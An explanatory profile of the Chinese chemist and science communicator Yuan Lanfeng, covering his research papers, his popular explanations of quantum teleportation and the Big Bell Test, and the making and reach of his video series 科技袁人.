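# Yuan Lanfeng: chemist and science communicator

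## What did Yuan Lanfeng study and research as a chemist?

Yuan Lanfeng (袁岚峰) is a chemist at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) and one of the country's best-known science communicators. Starting in 2015, Yuan became known for explaining quantum information, the study of storing, sending and processing information in the states of quantum systems. But Yuan trained in chemical physics, which applies the methods of physics to atoms and molecules.

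USTC is a public university in Hefei, in the eastern province of Anhui. It belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's main research organisation. Yuan has worked at the university's national research centre for physical science at the microscale (the Hefei microscale centre), formerly a national laboratory. "Microscale" here means the scale of atoms, molecules and slightly larger structures.

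### From student to associate researcher

According to USTC's *YUAN Lanfeng Wins the Award of Popular Science Communicator* (2019), Yuan began studying chemical physics at USTC in 1992, aged 14, and received a doctorate in chemistry in 2001. Yuan then did postdoctoral research in the United States, at Cornell University from 2001 and at Princeton University from 2004, before returning to USTC as an associate researcher in 2006.

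In *当科学家“走红” “科普网红”是如何炼成的?*, a 2019 profile for the state-run Xinhua Daily Telegraph, the journalists 杨 and 刘 give the same age at entry and add that Yuan completed the doctorate at 23, which fits the university's dates. They attribute the early start to Yuan's completing primary school and the first year of secondary school in two years.

Yuan entered USTC at 14, but not through its famous Youth Class (少年班), which admits students well below the usual age. People often assume otherwise, and Yuan regularly corrects them. According to 杨 and 刘, Yuan explains that the Youth Class is a separate department at the same level as chemical physics, the department Yuan belonged to. Yuan uses the phrase "a young university student outside the Youth Class" and says USTC has had many such students.

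At Cornell, Yuan worked under Roald Hoffmann, a theoretical chemist who later shaped Yuan's idea of a good explanation. Hoffmann shared the 1981 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on how chemical reactions proceed, and is known for deriving simple rules from the quantum mechanics of electrons. The university's account gives a starting date for Yuan's time at Princeton but no supervisor or subject.

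Chinese universities and institutes rank research posts separately from teaching posts, and an associate researcher (副研究员) is one step below a full researcher. English-language reports sometimes translate the title as "associate professor", the nearest teaching rank. USTC still described Yuan as an associate researcher in January 2019, more than twelve years after the return from Princeton. Yuan therefore seems to have held this rank when starting a public career in 2015.

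### The doctoral thesis and its prize

Yuan's most distinguished academic achievement is a prize for the doctoral thesis, which USTC lists among China's hundred outstanding dissertations of 2004. The English text describes the selection as happening "quickly", but the prize came three years after the doctorate.

This was a national competition across all subjects. According to a USTC notice on the 2009 round, China's Ministry of Education had run the selection since 1999. In that round, the ministry published the provisional results for two months of public comment, then issued the final list jointly with the State Council's committee on academic degrees. The list had 98 winners, and 363 other theses were nominated. Two of the winners and eight of the nominees came from USTC.

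By the time of the 2009 notice, 30 theses from Yuan's university, USTC, had won the prize. Three years later the total was 40, the fifth highest among Chinese universities, according to the university newspaper Zhongguo Keda Bao's *15名优秀学子分获全国优博论文奖及全国优博论文提名奖* (2013). That is about three a year over fourteen rounds, at a university strong in the sciences. The prize is good evidence that specialists rated Yuan's doctoral work highly, but it is little evidence about Yuan's later career, since the judges assessed only one early piece of work.

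USTC gives neither the title of the thesis nor the name of the supervisor. The official results should include both, because the 2009 notice lists a title and supervisor for every USTC thesis on it. Two senior chemists, Zhu Qingshi and Yang Jinlong, appear repeatedly among Yuan's co-authors, and either is a plausible supervisor, but joint papers alone are not enough to identify who it was.

### Buckyballs in a flat layer

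In January 2001, the year Yuan received a doctorate, *Nature* published a two-page paper that Yuan co-authored. *Topology of two-dimensional C60 domains* (Hou, Yang and colleagues, 2001) examines how C60 molecules order themselves in a layer one molecule thick. C60 is a hollow cage of 60 carbon atoms, placed like the corners of the patches on a football. Because the cage is not perfectly round, each molecule in a packed layer has an orientation as well as a position.

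Physicists distinguish several kinds of order in a flat crystal. Positional order means that the place of one molecule can be used to predict where distant molecules will sit. Bond-orientational order concerns the directions of imaginary lines between neighbouring molecules, called "bonds" although they are not chemical bonds, and it is complete when these lines point the same way everywhere. The two kinds of order normally occur together in a block of crystal, but a layer one molecule thick can have bond-orientational order without positional order, because heat disturbs the positions over long distances more than the directions. This makes flat systems interesting, and experimenters want examples in which the surface underneath interferes as little as possible.

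Hou and colleagues put their C60 on a layer of alkylthiol molecules, which are carbon chains with a sulphur atom at one end. The sulphur attaches to a metal surface, and the chain stands up from it. This layer separates the C60 from the metal, and the team regarded the C60 layer on top as an ideal two-dimensional system. They examined it at 5 kelvin, about −268 °C, with a scanning tunnelling microscope, which moves a very sharp tip just above a surface and measures the small electric current that crosses the gap. The current changes so steeply with distance that the microscope can show single molecules and, under good conditions, features within them.

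At that temperature the layer divided into domains, and within each domain every C60 molecule faced the same way. The team described this with a correlation function, which measures how well the orientation of one molecule predicts that of another some distance away. The function was constant within a domain, however far apart the two molecules lay, and changed abruptly at the domain's edge. Surprisingly, positional order and bond-orientational order both continued across the boundary. The layer resembled a tiled floor on which the tiles keep to one grid from wall to wall, but the pattern printed on them turns along a certain line. In an ordinary crystal, the grid itself turns at the boundary between two grains. Hou and colleagues described their finding as a new kind of topological order that arises from the way the molecules face.

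Yuan's share in this work is hard to measure. Yuan is the sixth of the paper's nine authors, and *Nature* did not then require papers to state who had done what. Yang Jinlong, the second author, works in quantum chemistry and computational physics, and researchers commonly need calculations to work out which side of a molecule a tunnelling image shows. Yuan may well have helped with that part, but this is a guess based on the specialities of the people involved. It would be wrong to present the paper as Yuan's discovery, but it does show that Yuan worked in a very strong group while still a doctoral student or only just past it. The first author, Hou Jianguo, later became president of USTC and then of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zhu Qingshi, the last author, was Hou's predecessor as USTC president.

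### Why chloroform absorbs light oddly

Yuan is listed higher on a paper about chloroform (CHCl₃), where he is second of four authors and Zhu Qingshi is last. In *Nonlinearity of the Dipole Moment Surface and Intensities Anomaly of CHCl3*, Lin, Yuan and colleagues calculated how strongly the molecule absorbs light at different frequencies. All four list USTC's laboratory of bond selective chemistry and its institute for advanced studies as their address. Judging by that address, the paper is probably an early one, from before Zhu's group began to publish under the name of the microscale laboratory.

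The problem is in spectroscopy, the study of matter through the light it absorbs or emits. Chloroform has one carbon–hydrogen (C–H) bond, which vibrates like a spring. Under quantum mechanics, the vibration can have only certain energy levels. Light can lift the molecule from the lowest level to the next, which produces the "fundamental" absorption, or directly to a higher level, which produces an "overtone". In most molecules, each successive overtone is much fainter than the one before. Chloroform does not follow the usual pattern of intensities because the fundamental of its C–H stretch is unusually weak.

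Absorption depends on the dipole moment, which measures how unevenly electric charge lies across a molecule. If *q* is the amount by which the bond is longer or shorter than at rest, the dipole moment can take the form

μ(*q*) = μ₀ + μ₁*q* + μ₂*q*² + …

The strength of an absorption from level 0 to level *v* is proportional to the frequency of the light times |⟨*v*|μ(*q*)|0⟩|², which links the two vibrational states through the dipole moment. For an ideal spring, the constant μ₀ contributes nothing, the linear term μ₁*q* produces only the fundamental, and the squared term μ₂*q*² produces the first overtone. So if μ₁ is small, the fundamental is faint, but the overtones are not necessarily faint. A real bond is not an ideal spring, which also gives the overtones some strength. The "nonlinearity" in the paper's title refers to the terms beyond μ₁*q*, and the title connects them with the anomaly.

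A second complication is that the C–H bond can bend as well as stretch, and two units of bending have nearly the same energy as one unit of stretching. The two motions then mix, an effect called Fermi resonance, and the absorptions appear in clusters, or polyads. A bending level that would hardly absorb by itself gains strength by mixing with the stretch. Lin and colleagues calculated the relative strengths within these clusters. They used a one-dimensional dipole moment surface, in effect a curve along a single coordinate, obtained from density functional theory, a standard method for computing a molecule's properties from the distribution of its electrons without fitting to measured spectra.

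Liu, Hu and colleagues in Zhu's group later extended the approach from one coordinate to three in *Three-dimensional ab initio dipole moment surfaces and stretching vibrational band intensities*, a paper Yuan did not co-author. This let them treat ammonia (NH₃) and stibine (SbH₃), which have three bonds to hydrogen instead of one. Their calculated intensities agreed well with the available measurements, which supports the general method but does not directly test the chloroform result.

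Surfaces and molecular spectra fit the wider pattern of Yuan's papers. Rankless' *Lan-Feng Yuan*, an automatic index built on the open database OpenAlex, lists 29 papers with a total of 539 citations. Most fall under chemical physics and spectroscopy. Four concern the movement of substances through nanopores and nanochannels, passages so narrow that molecules may have to go through almost one at a time. The totals are approximate because automatic indexes sometimes merge people who share a name. However, the main co-authors listed include Lin Hai, Yang Jinlong and Zhu Qingshi, which suggests that the entry is for the right person.

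### How far this was from quantum information

Yuan's research and quantum information share their mathematics. The mixing of stretch and bend in chloroform is a fair example. In the simplest case, with one stretching state *s* and one bending state *b*, each real state of the molecule is a superposition such as

cos θ |*s*⟩ + sin θ |*b*⟩

where the angle θ depends on how strongly the two motions interact and how close their energies are. A qubit, the basic unit of quantum information, has the same form: a superposition of two states, with a weight on each. Anyone who can calculate a Fermi resonance already knows much of the algebra in an introductory course on qubits.

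The two fields use this algebra differently. A spectroscopist starts with the mixtures a molecule already has and works out which frequencies it will absorb. A quantum information researcher prepares a chosen superposition, links particles by entanglement (so that measurements on them show correlations no classical account can reproduce) and measures them in a planned order to carry or process a message. Neither the C60 paper nor the chloroform paper is about quantum information. Yuan came to the subject as a scientist from a neighbouring field, better prepared than a journalist but without a specialist's research experience.

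Yuan describes it in much the same way. A news story led to Yuan's first popular article in 2015, and Yuan told 杨 and 刘 about happening to learn some of the background and then contacting colleagues in the quantum information group of Pan Jianwei, a USTC physicist. They were close at hand, since Pan's group published for years under the name of the same microscale laboratory. This access was a considerable advantage for a popular writer, but Pan's experiments are not part of Yuan's research record.

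It is unclear whether Yuan has published research since 2015. Rankless lists a total of 29 papers but doesn't give their years. In 2019 Guo Jianjian, a former student assistant on Yuan's video series, told 杨 and 刘 that Yuan personally wrote every script while also having teaching and research duties. Guo's account suggests that Yuan's academic job continued, but it doesn't show that Yuan published papers.

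## How did a chemist become a public explainer of quantum physics?

On 26 February 2015 *Nature* published a quantum teleportation experiment by Pan Jianwei's group at USTC. Quantum teleportation transfers the quantum state of one particle to another using entanglement and an ordinary message. In March the Chinese media reported a "major breakthrough" in "instantaneous quantum transmission" (量子瞬间传输). According to 杨 and 刘, the accompanying picture showed the transporter from *Star Trek*, which makes people vanish in one place and appear in another.

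USTC's quantum physics division used the same words as the journalists in a headline on 5 March, so the journalists did not invent the claim of a breakthrough. But the headline also included the technical term 隐形传态, roughly "invisible transfer of a state", which does not suggest that anything happens instantly.

Yuan then had fewer than 8,000 followers on Weibo, a Chinese microblogging service, under the name "Hu Bugui from USTC". Hu Bugui (胡不归, "why not go home?") is a phrase from the poet Tao Yuanming, and Yuan had used it on a university bulletin board since 1997. After consulting colleagues in Pan's group, Yuan posted 《科普量子瞬间传输技术,包你懂!》, roughly "Instantaneous quantum transmission explained, and you will get it, guaranteed!" It was the first article Yuan had deliberately written as popular science, and the flood of reposts and comments surprised Yuan. The title kept the misleading word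 "instantaneous", presumably because that was the phrase puzzling readers.

In *Talk show makes science simple*, a 2019 Shanghai Daily article, Yuan recalls that the press wrote a lot about quantum information in 2015 without explaining what it was. By 2019 the account had nearly 2 million followers. Quantum physics does not fully explain that growth, since Yuan's most widely shared article is about China's scientific standing.

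### How to teleport one qubit

Readers misled by *Star Trek* needed to learn that quantum teleportation moves a state but no matter, destroys the original state, and takes time. All of this follows from the procedure that Charles Bennett and five co-authors proposed in 1993. For each qubit, the procedure requires one shared entangled pair and two ordinary bits, according to *量子隐形传态(Quantum Teleportation)*, a guide from the Chinese quantum computing company Origin Quantum.

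Physicists call the sender Alice and the receiver Bob. Alice holds particle 1 in an unknown state,

|ψ⟩ = α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, with |α|² + |β|² = 1

Alice and Bob also share an entangled pair, particles 2 and 3, in the state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. Alice holds particle 2 and Bob holds particle 3, which may be far away.

Alice now measures particles 1 and 2 together. This joint measurement does not reveal the state of either particle. It only shows which of four entangled states, called Bell states, the two form as a pair:

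Φ± = (|00⟩ ± |11⟩)/√2 and Ψ± = (|01⟩ ± |10⟩)/√2

Rewriting the state of all three particles in terms of these four possibilities gives

½ [ Φ⁺(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩) + Φ⁻(α|0⟩ − β|1⟩) + Ψ⁺(α|1⟩ + β|0⟩) + Ψ⁻(α|1⟩ − β|0⟩) ]

where each bracket is the state of Bob's particle. Alice gets each result with probability ¼. Whichever it is, α and β are now at Bob's end, possibly in the wrong order or with a wrong sign. Alice sends Bob two bits to say which result occurred, and Bob makes the matching correction.

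| Alice's result | Bob's particle | Bob's correction |
|---|---|---|
| Φ⁺ | α\|0⟩ + β\|1⟩ | none |
| Φ⁻ | α\|0⟩ − β\|1⟩ | reverse the sign of \|1⟩ |
| Ψ⁺ | α\|1⟩ + β\|0⟩ | swap \|0⟩ and \|1⟩ |
| Ψ⁻ | α\|1⟩ − β\|0⟩ | swap, then reverse the sign of \|1⟩ |

The two bits travel by telephone, internet or radio, so they cannot travel faster than light, and Bob learns nothing before they arrive. If he measures early whether his particle is in state 0 or 1, he finds 0 with probability |α|² in the two Φ cases and |β|² in the two Ψ cases. Since the cases are equally likely, his overall chance of finding 0 is ½(|α|² + |β|²) = ½, whatever Alice's state was. Any other measurement also gives him fifty-fifty odds.

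Teleportation leaves only one copy of the state because Alice's measurement destroys the original, so it doesn't violate the rule that no machine can copy every unknown state. Such a machine would have to turn |ψ⟩ into |ψ⟩|ψ⟩ and |φ⟩ into |φ⟩|φ⟩. Quantum operations preserve the overlap between two states, so ⟨ψ|φ⟩ would have to equal its own square, which is true only if the overlap is 0 or 1. The machine would therefore fail for any pair of states that are neither identical nor completely distinct.

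### What the 2015 experiment added

Researchers had teleported single properties of particles since 1997. Pan, then a doctoral student in Anton Zeilinger's group in Innsbruck, was second author of the first demonstration. The new paper, *Quantum teleportation of multiple degrees of freedom in a single photon* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2014), which circulated a few months before *Nature* printed it, reports the transfer of two properties at once. One was the photon's spin, which appears as the polarisation of light. The other was its orbital angular momentum, which can be pictured as a left-handed or right-handed twist in the light wave.

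Two properties with two values each give four combinations, so the state has four amplitudes instead of two. The shared pair must be "hyper-entangled", meaning entangled in both properties. Alice's joint measurement now has 4 × 4 = 16 possible results, and she needs four bits to report which one she got.

Wang and colleagues describe this measurement as the hardest part. They first sent the two photons through a device that transmits one polarisation and reflects the other, and kept only the events in which one photon left by each exit. With the help of polarisers, this narrowed the 16 possibilities to four. A second stage examined the twist and could identify two of those four. But both photons sometimes left the first stage by the same exit, which would cause false signals in the second. So the team needed to detect a photon's arrival without destroying the photon. They did this with a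 smaller teleportation inside the main one, using an extra entangled pair. A successful joint detection showed that a photon had arrived and passed its twist to a new photon.

The experiment used six photons, and the joint measurement succeeded at best once in 32 attempts. The team tested five states and measured the fidelity of each transfer, which is 1 for a perfect match. Four states had fidelities between 0.62 and 0.68. The fifth, in which the photon's spin and twist were entangled, had a fidelity of 0.57. All five exceeded 0.40, the highest fidelity possible without entanglement, so the teleportation was real, though far from perfect. The team left out Bob's final correction, which they said existing optical components could perform.

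Specialists outside China were impressed. In the Physics World article *Two quantum properties teleported together for first time*, Commissariat (2015) called the work a crucial step forward, and Physik Journal's *Teleportation im Doppelpack* (2015) called it a technical masterstroke. In December, Physics World named it the breakthrough of the year. Later experiments enlarged the state in another way. According to the review *Advances in High Dimensional Quantum Entanglement* (2019), two teams teleported three-level states of a photon in 2019. These experiments are still very far from transporting a person.

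### Yuan's colours and shapes

Yuan explained the experiment again after the Physics World award, in a column for Guancha, a Shanghai news and commentary website. Yuan (2015) uses colour to stand for a particle's state. Particle A starts out red. After teleportation, the distant particle B is red and A has turned green, though neither has moved. Nobody needs to know A's original colour for this to work. Yuan then adds shape to represent a second property. A starts as a red cube, and after teleportation B is a red cube and A is a green sphere.

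The comparison handles the *Star Trek* picture well because it separates the state from the particle and makes clear that the original is lost, so the familiar puzzle about a person and their duplicate does not arise. In China Daily's *China's quantum leap* (2015), Pan described someone who leaves a key in Liechtenstein and makes an identical one in Beijing, which on its own suggests that there are two keys. Yuan also states that the procedure cannot go faster than light, because B reaches the target state only after an ordinary message arrives. He compares this message to a cryptographic key.

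The analogy is weakest on measurement because an unknown quantum state, unlike the color of a cube, cannot be read from a single particle. Yuan also says that changing one entangled particle immediately changes the others. This claim is common in popular accounts but can mislead, because nothing Alice does to her particle alters the statistics of Bob's measurements. A reader who remembers this claim but forgets the sentence about the message will be left with the original mistake.

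Yuan also presents the experiment more favorably than the paper does. He identifies preparing the hyper-entangled photons as the main difficulty and leaves out the joint measurement, the success rate, the fidelities and the missing correction. He claims that teleporting one property is useful only as a demonstration, and that practical use requires teleporting several. The paper claims only that transferring a particle's complete state requires teleporting several properties. Teleporting one is already useful in principle, for example in quantum repeaters, which are meant to extend entanglement over long distances.

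Other Chinese scientists were also writing for the public. Shi Yu, a physicist at Fudan University, stressed the same points about relativity and the ordinary message in a popular science journal article, *Demystifying quantum cryptography, quantum entanglement and quantum teleportation* (2016). Yuan's advantage was probably speed and setting, because the first explanation appeared on Weibo while people were still arguing about the news. Such explanations are still needed. *Teleportation is no longer just science fiction* (Stone, 2026) still introduces the subject to National Geographic's readers through *Star Trek*.

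### The Big Bell Test

In 2016 Yuan took on a more public role by helping to recruit volunteers for the Big Bell Test, an international experiment on entanglement. Volunteers around the world typed zeros and ones in an online game, and laboratories used these digits to choose their measurements.

A Bell test checks a view called local realism. On this view, particles have definite properties before anyone measures them, and no influence travels faster than light. In the commonest version, two stations each receive one particle of an entangled pair, choose between two measurements (0 or 1) and record +1 or −1. If *E*(*x*,*y*) is the average product of the results when the stations choose *x* and *y*, the test combines four averages:

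*S* = *E*(0,0) + *E*(0,1) + *E*(1,0) − *E*(1,1)

If each particle has a predetermined result for either measurement, *a*₀ or *a*₁ at one station and *b*₀ or *b*₁ at the other, each pair contributes *a*₀(*b*₀ + *b*₁) + *a*₁(*b*₀ − *b*₁) to *S*. One bracket is always zero and the other is ±2, so *S* cannot exceed 2 on average. Quantum mechanics allows values up to 2√2, about 2.83.

The argument works only if the choice of measurement is independent of the particles' predetermined answers. If something in the past influenced both, *S* could exceed 2 even under local realism. Physicists call this the freedom-of-choice loophole. Experimenters usually use physical devices to choose the measurements, but these devices are subject to the same physics that the test examines. John Bell, who devised the test, had suggested having people choose instead, though this was impractical in the 1970s.

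*Challenging local realism with human choices* (Abellán, Acín and colleagues, 2018) reports 13 experiments that advances in technology had made possible. About 100,000 people produced 97,347,490 binary choices, which went to 12 laboratories on five continents. The organisers needed a crowd because one person can produce only about three random bits per second. On the main day, 30 November 2016, the players supplied more than 1,000 bits per second for 12 hours.

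People are poor random number generators. The players typed 0 about 52.4% of the time and switched digits between entries about 64% of the time, whereas a fair coin would give 50% for both. The game used an algorithm to try to predict each entry, which encouraged players to be less regular. But the test can tolerate patterns in the choices, as long as the choices are independent of whatever determines the particles' behaviour.

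Most of the experiments strongly contradicted local realism. Photons in Vienna gave *S* = 2.639 ± 0.008, and superconducting circuits in Zurich gave 2.3066 ± 0.0012. Pan's group instead ran an experiment in Shanghai to find how well a local theory would have to predict the players' choices to reproduce the results.

Human choices close one loophole but leave another open. Light could cross the Earth's diameter in 43 milliseconds, much less time than people need to type and send their choices, so a signal could in principle reveal one station's choice to the other before the measurement. Abellán and colleagues acknowledge this and rely partly on the variety of their experiments to make it implausible that such signals explain the results. A separate study, *Analysis of assumptions in BIG Bell Test experiments* (2019), agrees that the project tested local realism but notes that most of the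 13 experiments needed additional assumptions. The conclusion also depends on human choices being free in the relevant sense, which no Bell test can establish.

Yuan had written about Bell tests a year earlier, in the Guancha column. He called a 2015 experiment in Delft the final word because it closed two well-known loopholes at once. He also told readers that such results hardly change scientists' minds, since nearly all of them already accept quantum mechanics. The Big Bell Test was designed to address a third loophole, which Yuan had not mentioned in the column.

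### Writer, host and commentator

Two days before the event, USTC's *The BIG Bell Test* (2016) called for volunteers and set a target of at least 30,000 players. In China Daily's *Quantum Theory Needs Your Help* (2016), a 30-year-old from Hefei said that quantum science was too complicated for ordinary people but that it would be "cool" to contribute. She added that it was for scientists to decide whether Einstein was right.

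Yuan's job was to make people care about the question as well as the game. USTC reports that its news centre handled recruitment in China, and that Yuan wrote an article for WeChat and hosted the Chinese broadcast, where he was also the science commentator. A caption in the experiment's paper partly confirms this. It records a spike in Asian participation at around 11:00 UTC, early evening in China, during a live event in Barcelona that "L.-F. Yuan" and USTC rebroadcast in Chinese. The timing suggests that the broadcast brought in players, though the hour and the wider media campaign may also have helped. Yuan is not among the paper's authors, which fits a role in communication rather than research.

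The university's account is less reliable on numbers. It mentions nine institutions, but both the paper and USTC's own call for volunteers give 12 laboratories. It also credits Yuan's commentary with inspiring "hundreds of thousands" of people to learn basic quantum theory and join the game. Only about 100,000 people played worldwide, so if the university's figure is right, most of those people must have watched without playing.

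### The Mozi Salon

Abellán and colleagues thank the "Micius Salon", among other organisations. Better known as the Mozi Salon (墨子沙龙), it is a public science forum named after an ancient Chinese philosopher. According to a note attached to the salon's *量子信息和量子技术白皮书 (合肥宣言)* (2019), USTC's Shanghai institute has hosted the salon since 2016, with a science association in the city's Pudong district and a USTC alumni foundation as co-organisers. The salon holds monthly events and aims to make current science accessible to anyone with a secondary education.

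Yuan has written for the salon's website, but it is unclear whether he has also spoken at its monthly events. The salon's description of its organisers does not mention him. In July 2020 the site carried his *评论:美国宣布量子互联网国家战略蓝图*, a commentary on an American plan for a quantum internet, taken from 风云之声, a WeChat public account on science and strategy. By then he had started making videos but was still writing at length, and the commentary directs readers to his 40,000-character series 《你完全可以理解量子信息》 ("You can completely understand quantum information").

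The commentary is about quantum key distribution, which uses quantum states to share secret keys. Yuan says the technique guarantees "unconditional security", meaning that no mathematical method can break it. The white paper on the same website supports this in principle, but adds that real systems also need well-tested equipment and that long-distance networks currently depend on relay stations that users must trust.

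Yuan says a common objection, that the technology must be useless because America does not pursue it, comes from 民科, a dismissive term for amateur scientists with eccentric theories. But some doubters held academic posts. In 2016 the journal 科技导报 reported that Wang Guowen, a retired physics professor at Peking University, denied that teleportation was possible, and that Cao Zhengjun, an associate professor at Shanghai University, worried about interference with quantum satellites. Experiments had already demonstrated teleportation. Cao's concern was about engineering, and an American plan to build a network does not resolve it.

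### A book for general readers

Yuan also explained the field in a book, 《量子信息简话》, whose full title the university translates as *Quantum Information Brief Introduction: A New Science and Technology Revolution for All*. The book may have grown out of the 40,000-character series, which has the same subject and a similar audience.

According to USTC, China's Ministry of Science and Technology included the book among its 100 excellent popular science works of 2022. The ministry has made this selection annually since 2011, and the 2022 list included three books submitted by USTC. The university says that Yuan connects science with philosophy, history and literature in the book and describes his own experience of popularising science. It also predicts that the book will be a "milestone" for popular science in China. USTC employs Yuan and submitted the book, so the ministry's selection is better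 evidence of quality than the university's praise, though being one of 100 selected works is a much more modest distinction.

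## How was the video series 科技袁人 made, and what does Yuan do now?

Until the end of 2017, Yuan explained science mainly in writing. On 1 January 2018 he began an online video series, 科技袁人 (Keji Yuanren), which USTC's English website calls "Yuan Technology". The Chinese title is a pun, since Yuan's surname sounds the same as the word for "ape" and a listener can also hear "technology ape-man".

### A conference and three trial episodes

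The series grew out of the Thinkers' Forum (思想者论坛), a conference where, according to 杨 and 刘, Yuan met the video studio Guan Video (观视频工作室). The studio made programmes in which established scholars explained current affairs, and its director, Zhu Wei, also wanted to try science and technology. People around Zhu doubted the idea because science programmes had very low ratings, but Zhu had noticed that more and more acquaintances were interested in science and science fiction.

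The first three episodes, made as a trial, drew a warm response on Bilibili, a video site known mainly for animation and comics. This surprised Zhu but not Yuan, who told 杨 and 刘 that curiosity is part of human nature. 杨 and 刘 give no viewing figures for the trial, so the account of its success relies on the memories of the people who made it.

Bilibili's scrolling comments did suit Yuan. They move across the picture as the video plays, and he often read them to see how viewers were reacting. Some of his later topics came from these exchanges. He was also glad when viewers with specialist knowledge pointed out omissions.

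The studio's ownership is less clear. 杨 and 刘 describe Guan Video as a team based at the China Institute of Fudan University in Shanghai. The studio's name begins with the same character as that of Guancha (观察者网), the Shanghai website that published Yuan's column on teleportation in 2015, and both dealt with current affairs. A connection is therefore likely, and the studio could have worked with both the institute and Guancha at once. But a shared character is weak evidence of ownership, and the profile does not mention Guancha.

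### Six people and a weekly deadline

By June 2019 the team had released more than 100 episodes in less than a year and a half, roughly one every five days. It had six members, including two USTC students who worked part-time. Yuan wrote all the scripts himself.

Yuan chose some topics from fields he knew well and could talk about with little preparation. Others came from the news and needed some extra reading. A third group was entirely new to him, and he joked that he was studying harder than he had as a student. The series covered chemistry, physics, economics and industry, and one episode used philosophy to analyse the reasoning of people who argue online for the sake of arguing.

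Zhu worked to make the programme lively, from the wording of titles to the style of speech. Zhu and Yuan sometimes disagreed about chasing popular news stories, because Yuan put accuracy before liveliness. Zhu also came up with the opening sequence, which runs backwards through time from selfies and social networks through mathematical formulas to the Moon landing, and ends with Yuan yawning.

Zhu told 杨 and 刘 that the order was deliberate. In Zhu's view, technology was most ambitious when the United States and the Soviet Union were competing in space, and it turned inward with the internet. Zhu also thought that internet audiences did not want an authority to hand down knowledge, and hoped the yawn would make Yuan seem more approachable. Some viewers replied that the yawn woke them up.

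Yuan was strict about details. Zhang Liwen, one of the student assistants, was nervous about showing him a finished cut because he corrected even small mistakes in the subtitles, such as punctuation marks typed at half the width of a Chinese character.

Guo Jianjian, Zhang's predecessor, recalled that Yuan choked up and wept while recording episodes about the death of the physicist Stephen Hawking and about Zhong Yang, a Fudan botanist who had collected seeds in Tibet. The team had at first planned to use various formats to liven up the programme, but Guo came to think that solid content and a good speaker were enough.

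### Six episodes on the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis was especially far from Yuan's field of chemistry, and he did not understand it at all when he chose it as a topic. 杨 and 刘 report that he read about it for several months, worked out how to script it, and then made six episodes about the progress of research and the stories around it.

The mathematics explains why he needed so long. The German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, in a study of how many prime numbers there are below a given size. It starts from an infinite sum:

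ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

For *s* = 2 the sum approaches π²/6, or about 1.645. Leonhard Euler had already found that the same function is a product with one factor for each prime:

ζ(*s*) = 1/(1 − 2⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 3⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 5⁻ˢ) × …

The factor for a prime *p* expands into 1 + 1/*p*ˢ + 1/*p*²ˢ + …. Multiplying these series together produces exactly one term for each whole number, because each whole number is a product of primes in only one way. A sum over all whole numbers therefore contains information about the primes.

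Riemann allowed *s* to be a complex number, σ + i*t*, and extended the function to values for which the sum has no finite total. This step is hard to explain to beginners because the extended function equals zero at *s* = −2, but putting −2 into the sum gives 1 + 4 + 9 + 16 + …, which grows without limit. The extension uses a different formula that agrees with the sum wherever the sum has a finite total. Presenters who leave this out leave viewers with an apparent contradiction, but including it requires them to explain what it means to extend a function.

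The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and also at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that σ = ½ at all of those other points. The number of primes up to *x* is close to the integral of 1/ln *t* from 2 to *x*, and the positions of those other points determine how far the two differ. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and the integral gives about 78,630, only about 130 too high. If the hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than the square root of *x*.

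As a quantum chemist, Yuan would have known complex numbers and integrals well, but chemists don't normally study the theory of prime numbers. Zhang told 杨 and 刘 that the effort showed the team was doing more than chasing the news. The news may still have prompted the choice of topic, since in September 2018 the eminent mathematician Michael Atiyah announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that other specialists did not accept.

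The problem was open when Yuan made the episodes, but a proof produced with AI settled it in November 2026. His account of the research is therefore out of date, though the mathematics leading up to the question hasn't changed.

### Leaving the studio

In May 2019, 科技袁人 separated from Guan Video and began running its own channel on Bilibili, which gained more than 140,000 followers within a month. 杨 and 刘 give no reason for the split.

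The team planned two more formats. In 科技袁人Plus, Yuan would talk with scientists from different fields. 科技袁周虑 would quickly survey the week's science news. Its title is another pun, because 袁周虑 sounds exactly like the Chinese term for π and 周 also means "week".

Yuan wrote every script, and inviting a specialist as a guest could supply knowledge that he would otherwise have needed months to acquire. The team had begun recording conversations with guests by June 2019. Jiang Jun, a professor of chemistry and materials science at USTC, took part in one about materials. He told 杨 and 刘 that Yuan asked expert questions and stepped in with a plain explanation when the discussion became too difficult, which an ordinary interviewer could not do. Jiang is Yuan's colleague and may be biased in his favor, but he describes a real advantage of having a scientist as host.

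On 30 May 2019 Yuan also recorded a programme with Po-Shen Loh (罗博深), head coach of the United States team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Pupils from a Shanghai secondary school joined them for a photograph afterwards.

It is unclear how long the two new formats lasted. A biographical note from July 2020 describes Yuan as the presenter of 科技袁人 and mentions neither format. They may have ended by then, or the team may have treated them as parts of the main series.

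### How large was the audience?

In January 2019 USTC reported more than 10 billion online views of the series, but in June 杨 and 刘 gave a total of more than 150 million across all platforms. A running total cannot fall, so at least one figure is wrong.

The university's figure is almost certainly the wrong one. The series was then a little over a year old and, at the average pace implied by the later episode count, would have had about 70 episodes. Ten billion views would mean over 140 million per episode, or about one for every ten people in China. The June figures imply at most about 1.5 million views per episode, which is plausible for a popular series on several large platforms.

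A translation error could explain the difference. Chinese has units for 10,000 (万) and 100 million (亿), so translators into English easily misplace zeros. If the Chinese text gave a total of just over one 亿, the English figure is 100 times too high. A total of 100 million in January would also fit the 150 million in June. This is only a guess about the original wording, but USTC's account of the Big Bell Test also has doubtful numbers.

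Shanghai Daily also gives more than 150 million views, but says the series reached this total "in less than a year", although it had by then been running for about 17 months. Both newspapers may have got the number from Yuan's team, so their agreement may not be independent confirmation.

Shanghai Daily reports three new episodes a week, while 杨 and 刘 describe one a week and sometimes two. The total of just over 100 episodes fits the lower rate. However, the main series and the two planned formats would together make three programmes a week, so Shanghai Daily may have been describing the new schedule after the split.

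Views do not measure the number of people reached, because someone who watched 20 episodes counts at least 20 times. Platforms also have their own rules about how much of a video a person must watch to count as a view. 杨 and 刘 also place the series in the top 1% of Chinese online popular science, but do not explain who made the ranking or how.

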